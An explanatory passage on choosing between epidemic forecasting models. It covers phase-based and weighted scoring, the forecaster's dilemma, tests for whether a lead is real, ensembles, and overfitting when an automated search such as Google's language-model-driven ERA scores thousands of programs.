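The COVID-19 hub's baseline predicted no change, like model A in the three-model example, which repeats the last value. Model A is the worst of the three during growth, but the hub's baseline beat most teams during growth and decline. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to the baseline's wider intervals, which were less overconfident. Only two ensembles, the hub's own and one called LNQ-ens1, beat the baseline in every phase. LNQ-ens1 stopped submitting in June 2021, so nobody tested it on the Delta and Omicron waves.

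Delphi's flu scores for 2024–25 were worst at the peak, almost the opposite of what Lopez and colleagues found for COVID-19. Differences in method may explain much of this. Delphi used raw WIS, while Lopez and colleagues adjusted for the number of cases, and Delphi's peak includes weeks of steep growth. These choices affect which phase looks hardest, so the two results do not show that COVID-19 peaks are easier to forecast than flu peaks.

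Delphi's rankings also changed between phases. Its climate_linear model, which combines the recent trend with typical counts for the time of year, was competitive during growth but fell behind at the peak and in the decline, probably because the season was higher and longer than earlier ones. But the standard deviation of the scores within a phase was often twice the mean, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

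Other hub evaluations give less detail. In 2023–24, CDC found that FluSight models' intervals had their lowest coverage on December 30, when admissions peaked. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, the hub's ensemble ranked second in the first season and fifth in the second, and it also performed less well in periods of rapid change. *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data* uses "phase" to mean calendar periods such as the Omicron wave, each of which can contain both growth and decline. Forecasts were notably worse in the early pandemic and the Omicron wave than in between, but that result gives no ranking for growth or decline.

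The US wastewater study has 133 weekly origins, enough to compare phases. It shows that model rankings change with horizon and region, but it does not rank the models by phase. For one of its best ensembles, errors at the four-week horizon grew when viral activity was high. The study does not test whether the ensemble also got worse relative to a baseline, and lists this as future work.

*Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* is more useful on this point because it reports overall and peak results separately. Its method, called epimodulation, reduces a model's forecasts to imitate an epidemic running out of people to infect. If a model forecasts ŷ for each coming week, the modified forecast is

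ŷ × exp(−θ × the sum of the forecast counts)

so high forecasts shrink the most. The method chooses θ by testing different values on earlier forecast dates. The table gives the reduction in mean absolute error for three simple models:

| Disease and model | All dates | Peak period |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, ARIMA | 10.0% | 19.0% |
| COVID-19, Holt-Winters | 12.5% | 23.3% |
| COVID-19, spline | 8.2% | 19.8% |
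| Flu, ARIMA | 17.6% | 23.9% |
| Flu, Holt-Winters | 17.7% | 24.4% |
| Flu, spline | 23.2% | 28.2% |

The researchers chose the peak periods in hindsight, using the dates of each disease's largest wave. The COVID-19 period ran from January 1 to March 1, 2022. US admissions peaked in mid-January, so they were falling for most of that period, which favours a method that only lowers forecasts. The flu period lasted four months and covered most of a season. The peak figures therefore provide little evidence of whether epimodulation can detect a coming peak.

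The figures for all dates are better evidence because they include the growth weeks, when lowering a forecast can make it less accurate. They still depend heavily on one wave. Assuming the forecasts were spread evenly over time, the COVID-19 peak period contained under 6% of them but accounted for about 40% to 55% of the total reduction in error. Epimodulation also improved the COVID-19 hub's ensemble, by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% before and during peaks.

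### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed that judging an epidemic model only by how well it forecast the surges can make a bad forecaster look better than a perfect one. If evaluators look only at dates when a disaster happened, a forecaster who always predicts disaster will do well.

In the simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and reports the correct distribution. The "extremist" knows it too but always adds 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes, which equals 2.5 units, to the forecast. Over 10,000 cases, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for the perfect forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

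The perfect forecaster does badly on those cases because extreme outcomes usually need luck as well as a high expected value. In this simulation, when the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages only 0.67. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, makes the same point with supermarket sales. If an item sold nothing on a given day, its forecast must have been too high, since expected sales cannot be below zero. Likewise, even a well-calibrated flu model's forecasts will be too low, on average, for the weeks that turn out highest.

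The problem gets worse as chance plays a larger role in the outcome. Lerch and colleagues found that when enough of the outcome was predictable, the perfect forecaster also scored best on the extreme cases. Around a turning point, epidemic outcomes several weeks ahead are probably closer to unpredictable than predictable.

### A numerical case

Suppose an agency has 100 origins. Admissions are rising at 40 of them, where the true chance of a surge is 30%. The chance is 5% at the other 60. Surges follow 12 of the rising origins and 3 of the others, which are exactly the numbers expected from these probabilities.

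An honest model reports 30% and 5%. An alarmist model reports 70% when admissions are rising and 5% otherwise. The agency uses the Brier score, a proper score that squares the difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for a surge, 0 for no surge). Multiplied by 100, a forecast of 30% scores 49 if a surge comes and 9 if it does not. Lower is better:

| How the agency averages | Honest | Alarmist | Choice |
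|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 origins equally | 11.3 | 17.7 | Honest |
| Only the 15 origins before surges | 57.3 | 25.3 | Alarmist |
| Half the weight on surges, half on the rest | 30.2 | 20.8 | Alarmist |
| Half the weight on rising origins, half on the rest | 12.9 | 20.9 | Honest |

As in the simulation, the alarmist scores best on the surges alone. It also scores best when the agency includes every date but gives surges and non-surges equal total weight, because each surge then counts almost six times as much as each non-surge. This weighting increases the best probability to report at a rising origin from 30% to about 71%, close to what the alarmist reports.

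Lerch and colleagues give the general rule. If g(y) is the true probability density of outcome y, and the evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is

f(y) = w(y) × g(y) / (the total of w × g over all outcomes)

A forecaster does best by reporting this distorted distribution instead of g. The two are equal only if w is the same for every outcome that can occur.

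In the last row of the table, the weight depends on whether admissions were already rising. The agency knows this before the outcome, so the weight is the same whether or not a surge follows. Multiplying a score by a positive constant cannot change which forecast is best at that origin, so forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

The same thing happens with growth, peak and decline. With 20, 8 and 29 origins in the three phases, giving each phase a third of the weight multiplies a peak origin's weight by 2.4 and a growth origin's by 0.95. Suppose growth is slowing, and the week has a 30% chance of turning out to be part of the peak and a 70% chance of being followed by more growth. If the agency labels phases from the finished curve, the model that scores best is one that forecasts as if the chance of a peak were about 52%. Weighting the columns equally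 in the three-model example is therefore safe only if they group origins by what forecasters knew at the time.

Even when labels are known at the origin, a little hindsight enters if the agency sets the weights after counting the labels. A surge adds rising origins in later weeks, which reduces the weight of every rising origin, including the one before the surge. The agency can avoid this by using earlier seasons to fix the weight of each label. The effect should be slight when there are many waves.

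### Scoring every date

The simplest remedy is to choose the model using all origins and use hindsight labels only for diagnosis. If model B has the best overall average but its worst errors come just after peaks, the agency might build a version that caps its forecasts. It should then compare that version with the others on every origin, including the growth weeks when a cap makes forecasts worse.

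Grouping dates by forecast also avoids hindsight. Tichy recommends collecting the cases in which a model made similar forecasts and checking whether their average outcome matches. For example, an agency could take all the weeks in which a model predicted growth of more than 20% and see how much growth followed. This is a good way to check one model for bias, but not to rank models, because each would have a different set of dates. To compare models, the agency can group the dates by a forecast that does not depend on the candidates, such as the published hub ensemble's.

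An agency that cares mainly about surges can use a threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every possible count z, the CRPS compares the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z with 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't, then adds up the squared differences. The threshold-weighted version adds up only the squared differences for counts above a level the agency sets in advance, such as 1,500 admissions. It still includes every date, so false alarms worsen a model's score.

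The WIS approximates the CRPS, so the agency can apply the same idea to hub forecasts by replacing every forecast value and outcome below 1,500 with 1,500 before scoring. Suppose a cautious forecast has a median of 1,400 and an 80% interval from 1,100 to 1,900, and an alarmist one has a median of 2,200 and an interval from 1,800 to 2,600. If 2,100 patients arrive, the cautious forecast scores 360 and the alarmist one 87. If 1,200 arrive, the scores are 27 and 487. The alarmist forecast's score is 273 points better when the surge comes and 460 points worse when it does not, so it scores better on average only if surges are likely enough.

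In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a threshold-weighted CRPS restored the perfect forecaster to first place, with a score of 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist. But a forecaster who knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes did almost as well, scoring 0.019. The ordinary CRPS separated those two much more clearly, with 0.46 for the perfect forecaster and 0.57 for the other. In further simulations, statistical tests based on weighted scores generally had no advantage over tests based on ordinary ones. An agency with two or three waves of data should therefore probably choose on the ordinary score, unless it has a specific capacity limit and differences below that limit matter much less to it.

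A threshold on counts also emphasises weeks with high counts, whether or not counts are rising. If early warning matters most, the agency can divide forecasts and outcomes by the last known count and set the threshold at, say, 1.25, which represents a 25% increase. The score remains proper because the last count is known at the forecast origin.

### The case for choosing by the current phase

All of this assumes that the agency wants to use one model for the whole season, which wastes information if model B is best during growth and model A is best at the peak. Lopez and colleagues note that forecasters cannot know the phase in real time but can estimate it, and they suggest that ensembles might improve by taking it into account. The team behind LNQ-ens1, the most accurate model in the comparison, adjusted its weights by hand every week according to the previous week's performance. The model's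 success is consistent with the idea that adapting helps, although Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the weighting, the data or one of the component models was responsible.

Redman and Mullany tested switching between two versions of their model on data from the 2024–25 flu season. The second version looks for similar episodes in past data and forecasts what followed them. It was better around the peak but worse before and after, because it predicted declines too early. When they used it only in the peak weeks, the national WIS fell by about 10% but was still worse than the baseline's. Once they also capped the forecasts, switching improved the WIS by only about 1%. They chose the peak weeks in hindsight and say that doing this in real time needs more work.

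How much accuracy survives in real time depends on how quickly the agency recognises a new phase. Take the 57 origins again, with the scores from the three-model example, and suppose the agency uses B during growth and decline and A at the peak. Each peak lasts four weeks. The table gives plain averages over all 57 origins:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Switching, phase known at once | 19.4 |
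| Switching two weeks late | 21.8 |
| Switching four weeks late | 24.1 |
| B throughout | 23.6 |
| C throughout | 23.8 |

A two-week delay removes more than half the gain, and a four-week delay makes switching worse than keeping B. False alarms also reduce the gain. If a holiday dip led the agency to switch to A for two weeks during each season's growth, the average with a two-week delay would rise from 21.8 to 23.2.

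Switching models can work, but not if the agency picks the model with the best scores over the last few weeks, because those weeks may all belong to one phase. A better method compares the models on all past origins with the same label as today's, from as many waves as possible. Some origins labelled "rising" were at or just before a peak, so B's overshoots there count against it. When labels are two weeks late, B's lead over C at rising origins falls from 6 points to 1.

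This method needs labels that forecasters can compute at the origin, several waves containing each label, and a model ranking within each label that holds from wave to wave. The last requirement is the hardest to establish. The example has only two peaks, and the inconsistent rankings in FluSight suggest that another model could easily rank first at a third peak.

An agency with data from enough waves can use nested origins to test the switching rule as one more candidate, computing each phase label from only the data available at that origin. The rule's score then includes the errors caused by late labels and false alarms. If switching beats the best single model over whole seasons not used to design the rule, the agency has good reason to use it.

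## Judging whether the best average is a real lead

Even when several models are equally good, one will have the best average. An agency should check how easily chance could have produced that lead before it replaces its model or adopts a rule for switching between models. The number of origins overstates the evidence for a lead because neighbouring origins tend to favour the same model.

### Paired differences

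The comparison starts from the difference between two models' scores at the same origin. For each origin t, the agency averages each model's scores over places and horizons, then subtracts one from the other:

d(t) = S(current model, t) − S(new model, t)

A positive difference favours the new model. The mean of these differences is its lead.

Pairing the scores removes much of the noise, because a week that is hard to forecast is usually hard for both models. Suppose each model's score varies between origins with a standard deviation of 15, and the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.9. If the agency had tested the models on unrelated weeks, the difference between two scores would have a standard deviation of about 21. On the same weeks, the variance of the difference is 225 + 225 − 2 × 0.9 × 225 = 45, so its standard deviation is 6.7. Without pairing, the agency would need ten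 times as many origins for the same precision.

### What 24 weekly origins are worth

Pairing does not remove the correlation between one week and the next. A model that handles peaks well will lead for several weeks in a row, and forecasts from neighbouring origins also share outcomes. If the correlation between one week's difference and the next week's is ρ, then n origins carry about as much information about the mean as this many independent ones:

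n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With a correlation of 0.7, 24 weekly origins provide about as much information as 24 × 0.3 / 1.7 ≈ 4.2 independent ones. The true standard error is then about 2.4 times what the agency would calculate if it treated the weeks as independent.

The formula assumes that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each week of separation (0.7, 0.49, 0.34 and so on) and that the mean and variance of the differences stay constant. It is also an approximation for long series, so the exact figure for 24 weeks is slightly different, at 4.8. If shared outcomes were the only cause of the correlation, and it was 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at one, two and three weeks apart and zero after that, 24 origins would be equivalent to about six independent ones.

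Real forecast errors can be more persistent than shared outcomes would explain. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, studied eight teams' forecasts of cumulative US deaths over 40 weeks from June 2020. Under squared-error scoring, an ideal one-week-ahead forecast has errors that are uncorrelated from week to week. The errors of the University of Massachusetts team had a correlation of 0.83. Within the first 20 weeks it was only 0.33, and within the last 20 it was 0.71, so part of the 0.83 reflects a jump in the size of the errors that winter. Such a jump also breaks the formula's assumption of a constant mean. (These are one model's errors, and differences between two models may be less persistent.)

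### A worked example

Suppose an agency uses model C, which damps the trend, and is considering model E, a more elaborate version that also uses wastewater data. Over one invented season, the paired differences are:

| Weeks | C's score minus E's | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8, growth | 1, −2, 0, 3, 1, −1, 2, 4 | 1 |
| 9–16, around the peak | 5, 14, 11, 22, 16, 19, 7, 10 | 13 |
| 17–24, decline | 2, −1, 3, 0, 1, −2, 4, 1 | 1 |

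E leads by 5 points on average. The differences have a standard deviation of 6.8, and the correlation between neighbouring weeks is 0.70.

The usual tool for this comparison is the test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. It divides the mean difference by a standard error that allows for correlation, and it estimates that correlation from the data instead of assuming a geometric pattern. Let γ₀ be the variance of the differences and γₖ the covariance between differences k weeks apart. One common version gives less weight to longer gaps and ignores those of four weeks or more:

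V = γ₀ + 2 × (¾γ₁ + ½γ₂ + ¼γ₃)

Here the four values are 44.3, 31.0, 29.1 and 13.5, so V is about 127. The standard error is √(127/24) = 2.30, and E's lead is 2.2 times that.

In a large sample, anything above 1.96 would be significant at the 5% level. But with 24 weeks, V is itself a rough estimate and often too low. Coroneo and Iacone, in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, showed how to correct the threshold for this. It depends on b, the number of weeks at which the weights reach zero divided by the length of the series, here 4/24:

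threshold = 1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³ = 2.46

| Treatment of the 24 weeks | Standard error | Lead ÷ standard error | Needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| As independent | 1.39 | 3.6 | 2.07 |
| As 4.2 independent weeks | 3.30 | 1.5 | about 3.1 |
| Diebold–Mariano, large-sample threshold | 2.30 | 2.2 | 1.96 |
| Diebold–Mariano, corrected threshold | 2.30 | 2.2 | 2.46 |

E narrowly fails the test with the corrected threshold. The 95% interval for its lead runs from −0.7 to 10.7, so the season's data are consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to a very large gain.

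### How far to trust the test

The correction matters most in samples of about this size. Coroneo and colleagues simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts over 20 weeks and compared their absolute errors. The standard test should have found a false difference 5% of the time, but it found one 11% to 19% of the time, depending on how correlated the errors were. The corrected version was wrong 5% to 10% of the time. With 40 weeks, the standard test was still wrong 10% to 14% of the time. *ForeComp* (2026) describes an R package that includes corrected versions of the test and gives an example from economics where only the standard test finds a difference.

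However, a test on a short series can confirm only a very large lead. From November 2020 to March 2021, the US hub's ensemble had a mean absolute error at four weeks ahead that was 38% lower than that of a simple benchmark, a curve fitted to the last five weeks of deaths. With 20 weeks of data, this lead was not significant, as the test statistic was 1.49 and needed to reach 2.57. In the previous 20 weeks, the ensemble's error had been 71% lower, and that lead was significant, with a statistic of 3.45. An agency that treats "not significant" as "equally good" would therefore reject some large improvements.

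Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, distinguish between a model's accuracy with unlimited data to estimate its parameters and its accuracy with the data at hand. A test of accuracy with unlimited data can favour a larger model even when poorly estimated parameters gave that model a higher error than the smaller one in the sample. An agency choosing next week's model will also have to estimate it from a short series, so it should compare the forecasts as the models would actually have made them.

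### Resampling blocks of weeks or whole seasons

Resampling, or bootstrapping, estimates the uncertainty without a formula for V. The agency cuts the series of differences into blocks of consecutive weeks, draws blocks at random with replacement until it has a series of the original length, and calculates the mean of that series. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the spread of the means to measure the uncertainty. Drawing blocks instead of single weeks preserves some of the correlation between nearby weeks.

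Block length is hard to choose. Short blocks break up correlation that lasts longer than a block. Coroneo and colleagues used blocks averaging only two weeks, although the corrected thresholds gave largely the same results. Long blocks leave too few to draw from. In the example, eight-week blocks would leave only three, with means of 1, 13 and 1, so about 30% of the resampled seasons would have no peak and a few would have three.

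Resampling whole seasons keeps each epidemic intact, but most agencies have only a handful of them. Suppose E's lead was 5 points in this season, and 1 and 3 in two others. Every resampled mean must then lie between 1 and 5, so the bootstrap would never produce a lead of zero, and E's advantage would look certain. An ordinary t-test on the three seasonal leads is more realistic. Their mean is 3 and the standard error is 1.15, which gives a ratio of 2.6, below the 4.3 needed for significance at the 5% level with three observations.

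When there are only a few seasons, one model can win them all by chance. If two models are equally good and each season is equally likely to favour either, the same model will win all three seasons 25% of the time. With five seasons the chance is still 6%, and it takes six to bring it below 5%.

### More than two candidates

An agency with ten candidates could compare each with the leader, but the leader probably ranks first partly through luck. Hansen, Lunde and Nason proposed the model confidence set as an alternative in 2011. The agency starts with all the candidates and tests whether their expected scores could all be equal, usually with a block bootstrap. If the test rejects equality, the agency removes the model whose score was worst relative to its uncertainty and tests the rest again, repeating this until the test no longer rejects. In a long enough series, the remaining set includes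 the best candidate at least 95% of the time.

The result is a shortlist, which is longer when the data do less to distinguish the models. With one or two waves, it may include nearly every candidate. A model with a poor average can also remain on the shortlist because its scores are erratic. Model B, which extends the trend, could remain after one season's data if most of its deficit came from a few overshoots at the peak, since those overshoots also make its average very uncertain. Being on the shortlist is therefore weak evidence that a model is good. The method also shares the bootstrap's difficulty with block length.

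### A lead that comes from one stretch

The Diebold–Mariano test assesses the average lead, regardless of when it arose. In the example, E beat C by a total of 120 points, and 104 of those (87%) came from the eight weeks around the peak. In the other 16 weeks, E led by an average of one point.

Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test, from 2010, looks for changes of this kind. The agency slides a window of m weeks along the series and calculates for each position:

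F = (sum of the differences in the window) / √(m × V)

It then takes the largest absolute value of F and compares it with a threshold that allows for the search over many windows. With eight-week windows, F peaks in weeks 9 to 16 at 104/√(8 × 127) = 3.3. The 5% threshold is about 3.0 when the window covers a third of the series. The test therefore rejects the hypothesis that C and E were equally good throughout, even though the test of the average found no clear lead.

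A plot of F over time also shows where the lead came from. Here the agency has fairly good evidence that E did better around this peak, but no test on a single season can show whether E would do better at the next one.

The fluctuation test can also find leads that cancel out. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026) point out in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* that a test of the average has no power if one model leads in the first half of a series and the other leads by as much in the second. Models B and C come close to this, because they tied on average over one growth, one peak and six decline origins even though their scores differ at every origin.

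Demetrescu and colleagues also describe two weaknesses of the fluctuation test, both of which matter in epidemics. It can miss short episodes because its windows cover a substantial share of the series, and its threshold is unreliable if the variance of the differences changes over time. Raw scores vary more when admissions are high, so the test may give false alarms around the peak, where it found E's lead. Repeating the test with log-scale scores is a sensible check.

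Their own test uses windows covering a much smaller share of the series, and they can adapt it to changing variance. In economic data, the test showed that professional forecasters beat simple statistical methods mainly during recessions, which are typically short, and did about as well as those methods at other times. But each window must still contain enough observations to average, so the test suits long records better than a single flu season.

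*Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) offers a simpler check for very brief episodes. It compares the most extreme value in the first three quarters of 2020 with that of the previous 20 years. If all 83 quarters were alike, the most extreme value would fall in the last three only 3.6% of the time. The same check on a three-week episode would need about 80 earlier weeks of comparable differences, more than three seasons like the one in the example.

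### Choosing when no lead is clear

The agency does not need a statistically significant difference to choose a model. Requiring significance at the 5% level favors the current model, which makes sense only if switching is costly or risky. If two models are equally easy to run and neither is in use yet, the agency may as well take the one with the better average.

Usually one of the candidate models is in use. Keeping it saves the work of switching, and staff already know how it tends to fail. Choosing the simpler model means there are fewer data feeds to break and fewer settings to get wrong. A common rule is to choose the simplest model whose average is within one standard error of the best.

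These rules can lead to different choices. E's lead of 5 points is more than twice its standard error, so the agency would switch to E under the one-standard-error rule, but it would keep C under the corrected 5% test. The agency should therefore pick its rule before it sees the scores. Here, E needs an extra data source, and most of its lead comes from a single peak. Keeping C and running E beside it for another season seems better, because that adds a second peak to the comparison with little extra work.

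The agency could also average the two models' forecasts quantile by quantile (the medians together, the upper ends of the 80% intervals together, and so on). The WIS of the combined forecast can never be worse than the average of the two models' scores. If C forecasts 900 admissions, E forecasts 1,200 and the actual number is 1,000, their errors are 100 and 200, but the combined forecast of 1,050 is off by only 50. If both are too high, as with forecasts of 1,100 and 1,200, the combined error is 150, the average of their errors. So if C averages 27 points and E averages 22, the combination will average 24.5 or better, though it may still do worse than E alone.

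### Ensembles against the best past performers

Hub records suggest that models that recently forecast best are hard to rely on. In *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, Moss, Tobin and colleagues (2026) evaluated about 100,000 predictions of daily cases from July 2020 to December 2022. A model's rank in recent weeks did not reliably predict its rank in later weeks. The equal-weight ensemble was rarely the best forecast, but it was first or second 66.7% of the time and in the top three 98.7% of the time.

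The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the ensemble combined only three models on average. There were usually four forecasts to rank, so a place in the top three meant only that the ensemble did not come last. A random ranking would put it in the top two 50% of the time and in the top three 75% of the time. The best single model, from Monash University, also matched the ensemble on its median forecast. The ensemble's main advantage was that it almost never came last and did not require the agency to identify the best model in advance.

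Choosing several recent top scorers instead of one does not clearly help either. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, used a year of forecasts for five European countries. Every week they combined the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best scores over the previous four weeks. On average, these ensembles scored about the same as the median of all the models. Each method tended to score better in some countries and worse in others, and for deaths the selected ensembles scored worse more often.

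Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024) had more success with selection in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, using US flu and COVID-19 forecasts from periods that included at least two rises and two falls. Ensembles of the models with the best individual records beat random ensembles of the same size 63% of the time. When they instead tried every possible combination and chose the one that had scored best as an ensemble, it beat random ensembles 87.9% of the time. A model helps an ensemble when its errors offset those of the other models, which individual scores do not measure.

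The studies conflict less than they first appear to. A random ensemble is easier to beat than an ensemble of all the models, and the best four-model combination only roughly matched the hubs' published ensembles. The longer and more varied record probably helped too. An agency with a few nearly tied models can follow the advice from Fox and colleagues to combine at least four models. Going from four to seven improved flu admission forecasts by only 2% on average, but it cut the spread in performance between ensembles by more than half.

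### Trained against equal weights

An ensemble can also include every model and give more weight to those with better past scores, an approach that forecasters call training. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, made each model's weight proportional to

exp(−θ × its recent relative WIS)

and chose θ anew every week from past performance. If θ is zero, all weights are equal. If θ is 5, a model with a relative WIS of 0.8 gets 2.7 times the weight of one at 1.0.

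The study is a good test of how far to trust an average over past dates because it had a development stage and a prospective stage. In the development stage, from July 2020 to April 2021, trained ensembles beat equally weighted ones for cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues then settled on a method that used the ten best models over the previous 12 weeks, and evaluated it on forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Training still improved forecasts of deaths but made forecasts of cases worse.

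A few models were consistently good at forecasting deaths, probably because they could use reported cases as an early signal of changes in the trend. Case forecasters had no such signal. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best scores by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to decline, and within a few weeks it had the worst scores. The trained ensemble gave it more weight just as its performance dropped. Much the same happened with another model in the Omicron wave six months later.

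Weighting models by the type of situation might avoid this. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* ranked models separately for different levels of transmission, and the resulting ensemble beat traditional ones. But the outbreaks were simulated and began in populations with no immunity, so the result does not carry over to seasonal flu.

For flu, Frutos and colleagues got more encouraging results at the state level than nationally. A weighted median trained on only the last two weeks of scores had a state-level WIS 13%, 3% and 4% lower than the plain median's in the three seasons from 2022–23 to 2024–25. Nationally, it was worse than the plain median in two of those seasons. One of two equally good methods would win all three seasons a quarter of the time by chance, and this method was one of six they tried.

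## Overfitting the validation dates by trying many models

Frutos and colleagues tried six methods, but a language model can write thousands of forecasting programs, and a computer can score them all on the same validation dates within days. The more candidates an agency tries, the more the best average score depends on luck on those dates. Rolling origins do not prevent this form of overfitting.

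Rolling origins limit the data each forecast can use, but they don't stop the agency from using the scores to adjust or choose models. Suppose model B, which extends the trend, overshoots the January peak, so the agency caps its forecasts at 1,200 admissions. The capped model still uses only data from before each origin and would pass any check for leaks. But the agency chose 1,200 because it knew how January turned out, so it can no longer use January to test the cap. Trying 2,000 different caps and keeping the one that scores best has the same effect, even if nobody looks at the January curve.

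### How good the best of 2,000 looks

Take 2,000 candidates that would all average a WIS of 28 over an endless run of dates. On the actual validation dates, luck shifts each candidate's average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If each candidate's luck is independent and follows a normal distribution, the best of them will appear to score, on average,

28 − 1.5 × 3.44 ≈ 22.8

The 3.44 is the average distance from the mean, in standard deviations, of the luckiest of 2,000 draws. The agency would think it had cut its error by 18%, but the winning model's error would return to 28 on new dates.

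Four times as many independent dates would halve the noise, and the best candidate would then appear to score about 25.4. Trying fewer candidates helps less, since the best of 100 would still appear to score 24.2 on the original dates. The extra dates have to be independent because six consecutive weekly origins, with a correlation of 0.7 between one week's score and the next, carry only about as much information as two independent dates.

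Real candidates are rarely independent of each other either. Two trend models that differ only in their training window will both do well while the trend continues and badly when it turns. Luck that all candidates share moves their scores together and gives none of them an advantage. If the correlation between any two candidates' luck is r, the formula becomes

28 − 1.5 × √(1 − r) × 3.44

| Correlation between candidates | Best of 2,000 appears to score | With four times as many independent dates |
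|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.8 | 25.4 |
| 0.5 | 24.4 | 26.2 |
| 0.9 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| 0.99 | 27.5 | 27.7 |

Overfitting is also less severe when the candidates fall into groups of similar models. If the 2,000 candidates are 20 families of near-copies, they behave like 20 candidates, and the best appears to score about 25.2.

An automated search can lose this protection by building each candidate on an earlier one. Suppose every revision of a program is worthless but shifts its validation score up or down, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, and the search keeps a revision whenever the score improves. About half the revisions will pass, with an average gain of 0.08. After 100 revisions the score will have fallen by about 4 points, although each program is nearly identical to its parent. (The gains would shrink eventually, as the search ran out of quirks in the data to fit.)

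### Real and apparent gains

If all the candidates are equally good, picking a lucky one does no harm beyond a false estimate of its accuracy. Usually they differ, and a search then finds a better model while exaggerating how much better it is. In the next table, the candidates' true scores vary around 28 with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise is again 1.5 and independent:

| Candidates tried | Winner's apparent score | Winner's true score |
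|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.6 | 27.0 |
| 200 | 23.0 | 26.5 |
| 2,000 | 21.8 | 26.1 |

Going from 20 candidates to 2,000 improves the best validation score by 2.8 points, but improves the selected model's true score by only 0.9. Adding dates would help more than adding candidates here. With four times as many independent dates, the model selected from 200 candidates would have a true score of 25.8.

A large search can also favour the wrong kind of model. Suppose 1,000 steady candidates have a true score of 26 with noise of 0.5, and 1,000 erratic ones have a true score of 28 with noise of 1.5. The best steady candidate will appear to score about 24.4 and the best erratic one about 23.1, so the search will nearly always select an erratic candidate even though its true score is worse. In an epidemic, the erratic candidates might be trend models that happened not to overshoot on the validation dates.

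Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied machine learning classifiers with settings tuned by validation score. They found that overfitting that score often had effects as large as the differences between learning algorithms. They concluded that low variance in a validation score matters at least as much as low bias.

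### A test that allows for the search

White's reality check, from 2000, tests whether the best of many candidates beats a benchmark, such as the last-value baseline, by more than chance would explain. The forecaster calculates each candidate's average lead over the benchmark and notes the largest. The forecaster then uses a block bootstrap to estimate how large the biggest lead would be by chance if no candidate were better than the benchmark. Each resample uses the same dates for all candidates, which preserves the similarity between them. Hansen's test for superior predictive ability, from 2005, refines the method so that adding very poor candidates is less likely to make the test miss a good one.

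The correction for trying many models can be large. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a single candidate fixed in advance must lead by about 1.6 standard errors, while the best of 2,000 independent candidates must lead by about 4.1.

Both tests require the scores of every candidate, including those the forecaster discarded, and enough dates to resample. Six consecutive weeks are far too few. In an automated search, the scores also determine which programs the search writes next, so different dates would have produced different candidates. Resampling the scores of the existing candidates doesn't account for this.

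### Google's search for forecasting programs

Google's COVID-19 forecasting software is also the most prominent product of a large automated search in epidemic forecasting. Its apparent lead over CDC's ensemble came largely from revised data. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) describe the search system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, a preprint that *Nature* published in 2026.

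ERA first gives a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a description of the task, the data and the score. The model writes a program, and ERA runs it and computes its average WIS on the validation dates. ERA then picks an earlier program for the model to revise, favouring programs that rank highly and those it has revised less often. It can return to any earlier program, so it can abandon a series of revisions that isn't improving the score. At the end, ERA returns the program with the best validation score.

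Each COVID-19 search covered 2,000 programs, though scores across ERA's tasks typically stopped improving after 300 to 1,000. Running 2,000 programs takes little computing time. Aygün and colleagues report that a COVID-19 program took 1.2 minutes to run on average, so all 2,000 would take about 40 hours on one machine, or less on several.

The programs forecast weekly hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories, for the current week and the next three. The team ran 14 searches for the 2024–25 season. In the first, it scored programs on the six weekly dates from October 5 to November 9, 2024, and tested the winner on November 16, 23 and 30. Each later search moved all the dates forward by two weeks. Over the season, the chosen programs had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble.

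Each search selected its winner on one set of dates, and the team scored that winner on later dates, much as in a nested layout. The average, 26, therefore describes the search procedure rather than the lucky score of one program in 2,000, which is a strength of the design.

However, only the evaluation rolled through the season. Each choice between programs depended on a single six-week slice, which could easily fall within one phase of the wave. The programs could train on data going back to August 2020, so earlier waves affected their parameters but did not directly affect the choice between them.

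### Revised data and a missing gap

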